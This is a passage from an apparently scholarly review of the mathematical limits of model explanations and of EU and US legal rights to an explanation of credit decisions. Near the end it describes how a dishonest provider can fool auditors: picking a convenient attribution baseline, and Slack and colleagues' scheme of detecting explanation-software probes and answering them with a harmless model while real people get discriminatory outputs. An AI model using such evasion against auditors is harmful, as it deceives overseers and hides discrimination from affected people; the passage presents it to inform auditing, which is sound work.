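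The guarantee requires the model to be $L$-Lipschitz. If the output rises by $\varepsilon$ at some point in the range, it cannot return to its original level within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$. An interval of width $2\varepsilon/L$ therefore surrounds that point, and any query inside the interval reveals the rise. The probability that at least one of $n$ random queries lands there is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

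For a rise of 0.01, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a radius of 0.05, each query detects the rise with probability $0.02/0.05 = 0.4$, so five queries detect it about 92% of the time. The test never gives a false positive, because the output never changes if the model doesn't use the watermark.

The result needs two corrections. In the paper's informal description, the auditor reports a problem only if the output rises by more than $\varepsilon$, and so would never catch a model whose output rises by exactly $\varepsilon$. The formal proof instead counts any rise. The proof also assumes that the whole interval lies inside the range. If the output peaks at the end of the range, half of the interval lies beyond it. Each query then succeeds with probability 0.2, and five queries detect the rise only 67% of the time.

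Choosing the queries instead of drawing them at random solves this problem. Queries at increases of 0.009, 0.025 and 0.041 are enough for certainty, because every point in the range is less than 0.01 from one of them.

The number of random queries needed rises steeply when several features change together. A random query has to land close enough to the peak in every feature, so with $p$ features the probability of success is $0.4^p$. The table's figures for random queries are calculated for a peak that is not near the edge.

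| Features changed together | Chance that one random query succeeds | Random queries for 90% detection | Evenly spaced queries for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 14 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 224 | 243 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | about 22,000 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 0.00000001 | about 210 million | 3.5 billion |

Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of queries needed for a ten-pixel watermark at roughly 20,000. A peak in a corner of the range is much harder to find with random queries. If the model reacts only when all ten pixels are close to their brightest, each random query succeeds with probability $0.2^{10}$, and detecting the peak with 90% probability takes about 22 million queries. The grid of 59,049 queries still finds it every time.

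No strategy avoids the exponential growth. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by dividing the range into small cubes. Any strategy with few queries must leave some cube almost unqueried, so it will usually fail to detect a model that is flat except for a small pyramid in that cube. With ten features and the numbers above, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cubes, so a strategy without false alarms needs at least 922 queries to reach 90% detection.

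Many questions are easier to answer than this one. For example, testing the ten pixels one at a time takes 30 queries and finds every large enough effect that a single pixel has by itself, but it misses effects that appear only when several pixels change together.

The auditor also has to know $L$, but $L$ is rarely known for a trained network. If $L$ is 10 instead of 1, each query on a single feature succeeds with probability 0.04, and 90% detection takes 57 queries instead of 5. An all-clear therefore depends on $L$, but a query that changes the output proves that the model responds to the watermark, whatever $L$ is.

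### Using a simpler model

Günther and colleagues call additive models the prime example of a class where SHAP should count as successful, because it recovers each feature's curve up to a constant. But a lender with an additive model can publish the curves themselves. The curves and one constant make up the whole model, so this explanation matches it exactly. An applicant can read off the effect of any change in income, small or large, and see any jumps in the curve, which a single SHAP score would hide.

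In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for models that are interpretable by design, urging people to use them for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Günther and colleagues quote Rudin as saying that post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". Rudin also argued that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, an idea later formalized in the complexity-gap theorem.

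Rudin also disputes the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, arguing that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on tabular data with meaningful features. When many different models fit the data equally well, there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

The experiments described earlier support both sides. On Han and colleagues' credit data, the neural networks were hardly more accurate than logistic regression, but Enouen and Liu's additive model did far worse than their network on bird photographs. Rudin's claim doesn't cover pixels, but the additive model was also clearly less accurate on the forest cover data, a table of meaningful features.

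Additive models are only one kind of interpretable model. Adding interactions can close their accuracy gap with black-box models, but it also makes them harder to read. Ten features have 45 pairs and 120 triples, and each one that the model uses needs its own plot. The sensible way to measure the gap is to train an interpretable model and a black-box model on the same data. Even a gap of one percentage point means 100 more wrong decisions in 10,000 applications, and a lender has to weigh those against the value of an exact explanation.

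For images, developers can limit the curvature of a network's output instead of making the network additive, as in the accurate low-curvature classifiers mentioned earlier. The guarantee comes from this limit, which bounds the error of the tangent plane. Günther and colleagues also cite 1-Lipschitz networks, whose developers argue that they are easier to explain, and the finding that the gradients of robust models often look meaningful to people while those of ordinary networks look like noise. However, looking meaningful makes a gradient plausible, not necessarily faithful.

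A Lipschitz bound provides a different guarantee. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network decides by the sign of its score, and an applicant's score is $-0.3$. No input less than 0.3 away can get the other decision, because the score cannot rise by 0.3 over a shorter distance. Anyone who knows the score and the bound can work this out without searching nearby inputs. But the bound does not make the gradient reliable, because it does not limit curvature.

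Some of the impossibility results apply even to simple models. Retraining a linear model can reverse the importance ranking of two correlated features. For the simple rule "accept if $|x| \ge 1$", no continuous attribution score provides recourse for everyone the rule rejects.

### Claims about a region

If the model has to stay complex, the explanation can include more information. Günther and colleagues recommend explanations that cover a region around the input, because these remain informative even for some very rich model classes.

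For gradient explanations, the developer reports the gradient, a radius $r$ and a limit $\beta$, and asserts that the slope changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ within that radius. Günther and colleagues call this a *locally stable* explanation. If the assertion is true, the tangent differs from the model's output by at most $\beta r^2/2$ anywhere within the radius, regardless of how the model behaves outside it.

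For example, the wiggly line $0.5t + 0.005\sin(2000t)$ has a gradient of 10.5 at 0. An honest developer would have to report $\beta = 20{,}000$, which guarantees an error of at most 0.01 only within 0.001 of 0, so the reader can see that the slope of 10.5 is useless for larger changes.

Because the slopes of a ReLU network jump, it has a locally stable gradient only where it is exactly linear throughout the region.

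Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals guarantee the model's decision throughout a region instead of limiting its slope. For the applicant who plans to save up and apply again at 34, the most useful guarantee would cover a box around the target, such as "applicants aged 32 to 36 with at least \$14,000 and all other details unchanged get the loan".

*Formal verification* can prove claims of this kind. Instead of trying inputs one by one, a verifier computes bounds on the output over the whole region. Suppose a small network gives the score

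$$f(t) = 0.5 + \max(0, t) - \max(0, t - 0.2)$$

and approves the loan if the score is positive. The developer wants to prove that everyone with $t$ between $-1$ and 1 gets the loan.

1. **Bound each unit separately.** The first unit is between 0 and 1 and the second is between 0 and 0.8, so the score is at least $0.5 + 0 - 0.8 = -0.3$. This proves nothing, because it combines the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of the other, and these never occur together.
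2. **Split the range at 0.2.** Up to that point the second unit is 0, so the score is at least 0.5.
3. **Check the other half.** Above 0.2 both units are active, and the score is $0.5 + t - (t - 0.2) = 0.7$.

The score is positive in both cases, so the claim is proved.

Exact verification can take a lot of computation. Each unit that the bounds leave undecided can double the number of cases, so 100 such units can produce about $10^{30}$ cases. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and no known method is fast for all of them. Verifiers therefore split units into cases only when the bounds are not enough, and they sometimes stop without an answer. Smaller regions are easier to verify because fewer units remain undecided.

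Verification can also make an ordinary counterfactual more informative without finding the nearest one. Suppose a search shows that adding \$10,000 to the balance gets the applicant the loan, and a verifier proves that no increase below \$8,000 does. The smallest sufficient increase is then between \$8,000 and \$10,000, which is usually precise enough for a savings plan.

When a proof would take too much computation, random sampling provides a weaker guarantee. If 1,000 random inputs from a box all get the same decision, then with 95% confidence, at least 99.7% of the box gets that decision. Sampling requires no knowledge of the model's structure, but it doesn't guarantee the decision for any one applicant.

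Neither method makes the regions larger. If the features are independent and a box covers the middle 80% of each, it contains 11% of applicants when there are ten features and 0.1% when there are thirty. A developer can therefore fully guarantee a claim that doesn't apply to most applicants.

### Training a model for checkable explanations

Deletion tests can mislead if a language model never saw masked text during training. Andreas Madsen and colleagues therefore mask random words during fine-tuning, so that the model learns to classify texts with any number of words missing. When a word is then masked in a test, the change in the output measures the effect of removing it. They can also search directly for the explanation that does best on the deletion test.

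Suppose such a model gives a film review a 90% probability of being positive, and the explanation attributes this to the word "superb". If that is right, masking the word should lower the probability. Anyone with access to the model can test this with one extra run, because the model was trained to handle masked inputs. A drop to 30%, for example, would confirm the explanation.

Masked training does not establish which test is right, since tests that keep words and tests that remove them can still rank explanations differently. Exhaustive search is also impractical for long texts, since even a 20-word text has about a million possible masks.

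The approach also requires control over training, so an outside auditor cannot apply it to a deployed model. A developer who retrains a model this way explains the new model, not the old one.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find the algorithm that a network runs and the parts that run it. Most of the theorems treat two networks with identical outputs as the same model. Researchers can tell such networks apart by measuring and changing the activity of individual units, so those theorems do not directly limit this approach. But evidence from inside a network may also fit several explanations.

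*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check for (1,0) and (0,1) separately.

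The researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. These circuits had about 536 possible readings each, on average. A reading assigns a logical operation to every unit in a way that matches the unit's activity.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

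Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but no network had exactly one reading. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

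These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. Their circuit test also shows only that part of the network can perform the task alone, not that the full network relies on that part. If a network computes XOR by two separate routes, each route passes the test, and the correct explanation includes both. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out.

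Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its use. If two explanations both predict how the network behaves and how to change it, an engineer can use either, but an auditor who wants to know whether the network runs a forbidden procedure needs to know which one is true.

### How much freedom the mapping has

Researchers use *interchange interventions* to test whether a network runs a particular algorithm. They run the network on one input, replace part of its activity with the corresponding activity from a second input, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap is made to the matching variable. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of interventions for which the two outputs match. The test requires a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, and its result depends on which maps are allowed.

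*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with four bits. One program checks whether the first two bits are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and returns 1 if the two results agree. Another program makes the first check but then computes the answer from all four bits, so it never stores the result of the second check. That result can still be computed from the first check and the answer, and an invertible relabelling turns the second program into the first. Whether the second program "contains" the second check depends on whether we accept this relabelling.

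Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The theorem makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
- Some activity in each layer can produce any given output.
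- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The map can act as a lookup table. The activity identifies the input, so the map can return whatever value the algorithm would have computed for that input. Because every output is reachable, the map can also turn each swapped state into one that produces the required answer.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because flexible maps matched algorithms even to networks that could not do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible non-linear map, untrained language models with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. A model that has learned nothing cannot be running the algorithm, so the match must have come from the map.

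The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. In another task, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% even with the flexible map. More importantly, accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested the sentence maps on names that had not appeared in training. A map that captured how the network handles sentences should also work for new names.

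Geiger and colleagues defend the method along similar lines. Philosophers have long known that if the mapping can be chosen freely enough, almost any physical system "computes" almost anything, and many concluded that mappings need stricter rules. Geiger and colleagues argue that the best way to study which mappings to accept is through generalisation and prediction, and the mappings for untrained models fail by that standard.

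Another common answer is to allow only linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the linear map's accuracy rose during training along with the model's performance, as one would hope, but was sometimes higher than the model's. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but admit that they cannot formally justify the choice. There is also evidence that some networks store information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

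Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The most restricted maps, which only rotate the space of activity, failed to find meaningful variables in harder tasks, but more flexible maps made false discoveries more likely.

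### Certifying one claim at a time

Specific claims about a network's internals can still have guarantees. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask when a finite number of interventions can establish such a claim. The answer depends on the most similar network for which the claim would be false. Let $D^*$ be the average amount of information per intervention that separates the real network from that one, under the best choice of experiments. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. Otherwise, a certificate with an error probability of at most $\alpha$ that is sure to succeed needs at least

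$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions on average. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$, this is about 300.

Experiments limited to a network's inputs and outputs can have a $D^*$ of zero, because networks with identical behaviour can work differently. He et al. trained 30 networks that all tell with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

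They then tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of them. For 89%, the number of interventions was within the range they had registered beforehand.

This success is compatible with the many explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because the certified claims are more modest. A typical claim is that some set of at most two attention heads (components that move information between words) carries the answer. Several sets can do so at once, and certifying the claim does not require deciding which set is "the" mechanism.

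Such claims also depend on a threshold for how often swapping the set's activity must change the answer as expected. Halving the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. The threshold can also change how many heads the set must include. For five models that differed only in their random seed, two heads were enough at a threshold of 90%, but some of the models needed three at 95%.

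## What the results mean for audits and legal rights to an explanation

A lender can choose to offer the guarantees described above, but a rejected applicant is entitled only to what the law requires. EU and US laws both require some explanation when a lender rejects an applicant. The theorems' relevance depends on whether these laws require a faithful account of the model, a reason the applicant can contest, or advice on what to change.

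### What the laws require

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets people ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" when it bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that score people for credit or jobs. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

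Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed three sections of Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before those rules apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the amended Act leaves few private lenders with any duty under Article 86 before December 2027. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the regulation's preamble discusses it mainly in terms of providers' obligations.

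Article 13 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and, where applicable, its capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Before December 2027, a bank that bought its model may owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86 but be unable to use Article 13 to get the necessary information from the supplier.

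The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains in its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used, and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The court suggests it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

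In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score, so the rule excludes the "tautological" explanation that Günther and colleagues warn about. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

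| Provision | Faithful account of the model? | Reason to contest? | Advice on what to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | only the system's role and the decision's main elements | implied | no |
| AI Act, Article 13 | enough for the user organisation to interpret the output | no | no |
| GDPR, as the court reads it | how the company used this person's data | yes | no, though the effect of different data may be appropriate |
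| Regulation B | the principal reasons | indirectly | no |

None of these provisions requires a complete description of the model or guarantees that a person who follows the explanation will succeed next time. The conflict between recourse and robustness is therefore a problem for people who want advice, but it doesn't make any of these laws impossible to obey.

Regulation B allows something close to SHAP. Its commentary accepts several ways of selecting reasons, including finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose an additive scorecard gives someone 20 points for income, where the average is 35, and 10 points for credit history, where the average is 15. The shortfalls are 15 and 5, so income comes first. With all applicants as the baseline, the marginal SHAP scores are exactly −15 and −5. The random-guessing theorem shows that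 such scores can mislead people about the effect of earning slightly more, but Regulation B doesn't require lenders to state that effect.

The match is worse for models with interactions between features. In the earlier example of the two loan officers, the feature that determined whose vote counted had a SHAP score of zero. A lender that picked its reasons for refusal by score would leave that feature out, even though it contributed to the decision.

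### Are uninformative explanations unlawful?

Günther and colleagues doubt that local post-hoc explanations in their current form could be appropriate under the AI Act. They argue that people can't deduce anything tangible from such explanations unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a region.

This argument holds only if a "meaningful" explanation under Article 86 must also be "informative" in the mathematical sense, meaning that it reduces the complexity of the set of possible models. That is doubtful. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that its model estimated a 12% risk of default, that it refuses anyone above 10%, and that a missed payment in March raised the estimate. An applicant who did pay in March can point out the mistake in the data without learning anything about how the model treats other people.

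The argument is stronger if the applicant accepts the data and disputes how the bank used them. To judge whether one missed payment should have mattered so much, they need to know what the model would have predicted without it. They generally can't learn this from a SHAP score, but the bank can find out by changing the entry and running the model again. The Court of Justice suggested providing this kind of information. If the decision changes, the result is a weak counterfactual, which is uninformative for many rich model classes, but it is still true, specific and relevant to the dispute.

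BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, a list of SHAP scores alone is a poor explanation. The theorems support this conclusion but don't show that every short explanation is poor.

### Rao's three goals

Rao claims that regulators cannot combine unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error. Rao also suggests that some regulatory proposals implicitly require something impossible.

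Even without the weaknesses in the proof discussed earlier, Rao's result would not carry over to the law, because Rao defines an explanation as a function that approximates the model over the whole input space, whereas a rejected applicant asks about one decision. The Court of Justice even treats a complete algorithm as an inadequate explanation, although nothing could be more faithful to the model.

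Rao's theorem would matter to a regulator who wanted a short document that reproduced every decision of an arbitrarily complex model. Even then, the regulator could require simple models for certain decisions instead of allowing arbitrarily complex ones. The theorem would make that choice clearer, but it wouldn't show that regulation had failed.

### Auditing for proxy discrimination

A *proxy* is a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic, as a neighbourhood can stand in for ethnicity. Caraker and colleagues claim that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are "provably unreliable" when features are correlated, because the result can depend on the random seed used in training.

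An audit can pass one model and fail another that makes nearly the same decisions, as the pair of models from the section on stability shows. Let $x_1$ be income and $x_2$ a neighbourhood score, with a correlation of 0.98, and suppose an auditor fails any model that ranks the neighbourhood score first. Then $1.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ passes and $0.9x_1 + 1.1x_2$ fails. But if the lender approves everyone with an above-average output, the two models disagree about only 6 applicants in 1,000. If an ethnic group makes up a fifth of applicants, the two models' approval rates for that group can differ by at most about 3 percentage points, even if every disagreement concerns a member of the group.

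So the audit reaches opposite conclusions about two models that treat people almost identically. The ranking correctly describes each model's formula, but the auditor has used it to judge the models' effects on people. Comparing approval rates between groups would measure those effects directly and give nearly the same result for both models. It would not show whether a difference in rates was justified, which is a separate legal question.

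Correlated features can keep a stable order, as age and credit history did in Caraker and colleagues' own loan data, so the verdict is not always a coin flip.

Caraker and colleagues also apply their result to credit notices. They describe a lender whose model uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio, which typically have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value. Over 20 training runs, each feature might rank first about half the time, so the main reason in the notice would depend on the random seed. However, Regulation B concerns the model the lender used. If retraining changes the model, the true reasons can change too, and both notices may be accurate. An applicant could still reasonably object that the reason was arbitrary, but that objection concerns the choice of model. A notice can also list several reasons, so both features may appear whatever their order.

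They also claim that suppliers must disclose this instability under Article 13(3)(b)(ii) as a "known and foreseeable circumstance", but that point concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Point (iii) requires suppliers to disclose circumstances of the system's intended use or foreseeable misuse that may put fundamental rights at risk. Unstable rankings would plausibly qualify if the supplier expected banks to use them to check for discrimination. If nobody used the rankings, it is hard to see how their instability would put anyone's rights at risk.

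### When the provider has something to hide

The discussion so far has assumed an honest provider. Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider providers whose interests conflict with those of the people receiving the explanations. For example, a lender facing a discrimination claim would prefer an explanation that looks harmless, and the lender usually chooses the explanation method, its settings and the baseline.

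A lender's explanation can mislead even when every number in it is correct. In the earlier example of the product $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, switching the baseline from $(0, 2)$ to $(2, 0)$ cuts the Integrated Gradients score of $x_1$ from 3 to 0. If $x_1$ is the suspicious feature, the lender can make it appear to play no part by reporting the score from the second baseline. Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for selecting reasons, so a lender has some freedom to pick a convenient one.

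A provider can also build the model to deceive the explanation software. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME and the usual versions of SHAP often query the model on combinations of features that no real person has. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these artificial inputs and combined it with two models:

1. If the input looks real, the system uses a discriminatory model, for instance one that predicts reoffending from race alone.
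2. If the input looks artificial, the system uses a harmless model that depends on an unrelated feature.

Real defendants therefore get discriminatory predictions, but the explanation software mostly gets outputs from the harmless model, so it tends to attribute the predictions to the unrelated feature. An auditor who runs the software independently gets the same misleading result. Probing the model only with realistic inputs makes the trick harder, because the detector is less able to distinguish them from real cases.

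### How many queries an auditor needs

A dishonest provider could also skip the software and invent explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether an auditor could catch this by collecting the data, decisions and explanations of many people and checking them against one another. Each explanation is again a region with its own simple classifier. It is bad if the classifier gets the decision wrong for more than a tolerated share of the people in the region. The auditor wants to estimate what share of explanations are bad.

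The auditor sees only a random sample of people, so the audit depends on each region's local mass, the probability that a random person falls inside it. Let $\Lambda$ be the smallest local mass. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditor, there are models and explanations for which the estimate is unreliable unless the sample is very large. The necessary size approaches the order of $1/\Lambda$ as the auditor demands more precision. An auditor can succeed with a sample of roughly that order by simply comparing each explanation with the other people in its region.

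For example, suppose applicants have ten independent features and each explanation covers a fifth of the range of every feature. The local mass is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. With 100,000 applicants, a typical region contains only the person who received the explanation.

Pooling the data still lets the auditor estimate how often the explanations are wrong on average. There are about ten billion ways to pair one applicant's explanation with another applicant, and in roughly 1,000 of them the other applicant falls inside the explanation's region, which is enough for the estimate. But an average of 10% could mean that every explanation is wrong for 10% of its region, or that a fifth of them are made up and wrong half the time while the rest are perfect. To tell these possibilities apart, the auditor needs regions that contain at least two other applicants, and can expect only about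 five such regions.

The difficulty comes from having to wait for applicants who fall inside an explanation's region. An auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs can test one explanation with 1,000 queries inside its region and estimate its error to within about 3 percentage points. The number of queries needed doesn't grow with the number of features, although for real data the auditor would have to generate realistic applicants.

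The law therefore needs to give auditors access to the model as well as to its explanations. The 2026 amendments let the EU's AI Office order access to the systems it supervises, but FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes these as mainly systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems in very large online platforms. A typical bank's credit model doesn't fall into either group. Under the GDPR, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. That authority or court can examine the information independently, but the ruling doesn't expressly provide for running the model on new inputs.

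### Explanations that disclose their limits

An explanation can be useful in law without describing the whole model, provided that it makes clear what it covers. A lender might write:

> Your score was 580 and we require 620. Compared with our average applicant, your two missed payments lowered your score the most. The model we used would have approved you if you had no missed payments and all other details were unchanged. We have not tested other changes, and we may use a different model if you apply again.

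The applicant can dispute the missed payments, and anyone with access to the model can check the rest. The notice is only partially faithful, because it leaves out almost everything about how the model would treat other people, but it gives a reader no reason to think it covers them. The lender could also state the region in which the explanation holds, as Günther and colleagues recommend.

The disclosure has to be specific. A warning that "these reasons are approximate" gives the applicant nothing to check and could excuse almost any explanation. If a lender had to publish its baseline, it could not easily use the trick with $(2, 0)$, because a reader would see that $x_1$ had the same value in the baseline and the application and so could only score zero.

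Disclosure would not stop the method that Slack and colleagues demonstrated. The provider could truthfully name the software, settings and baseline, and the explanation would still describe a model that the provider never uses on real applicants. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the decisions that real people received.
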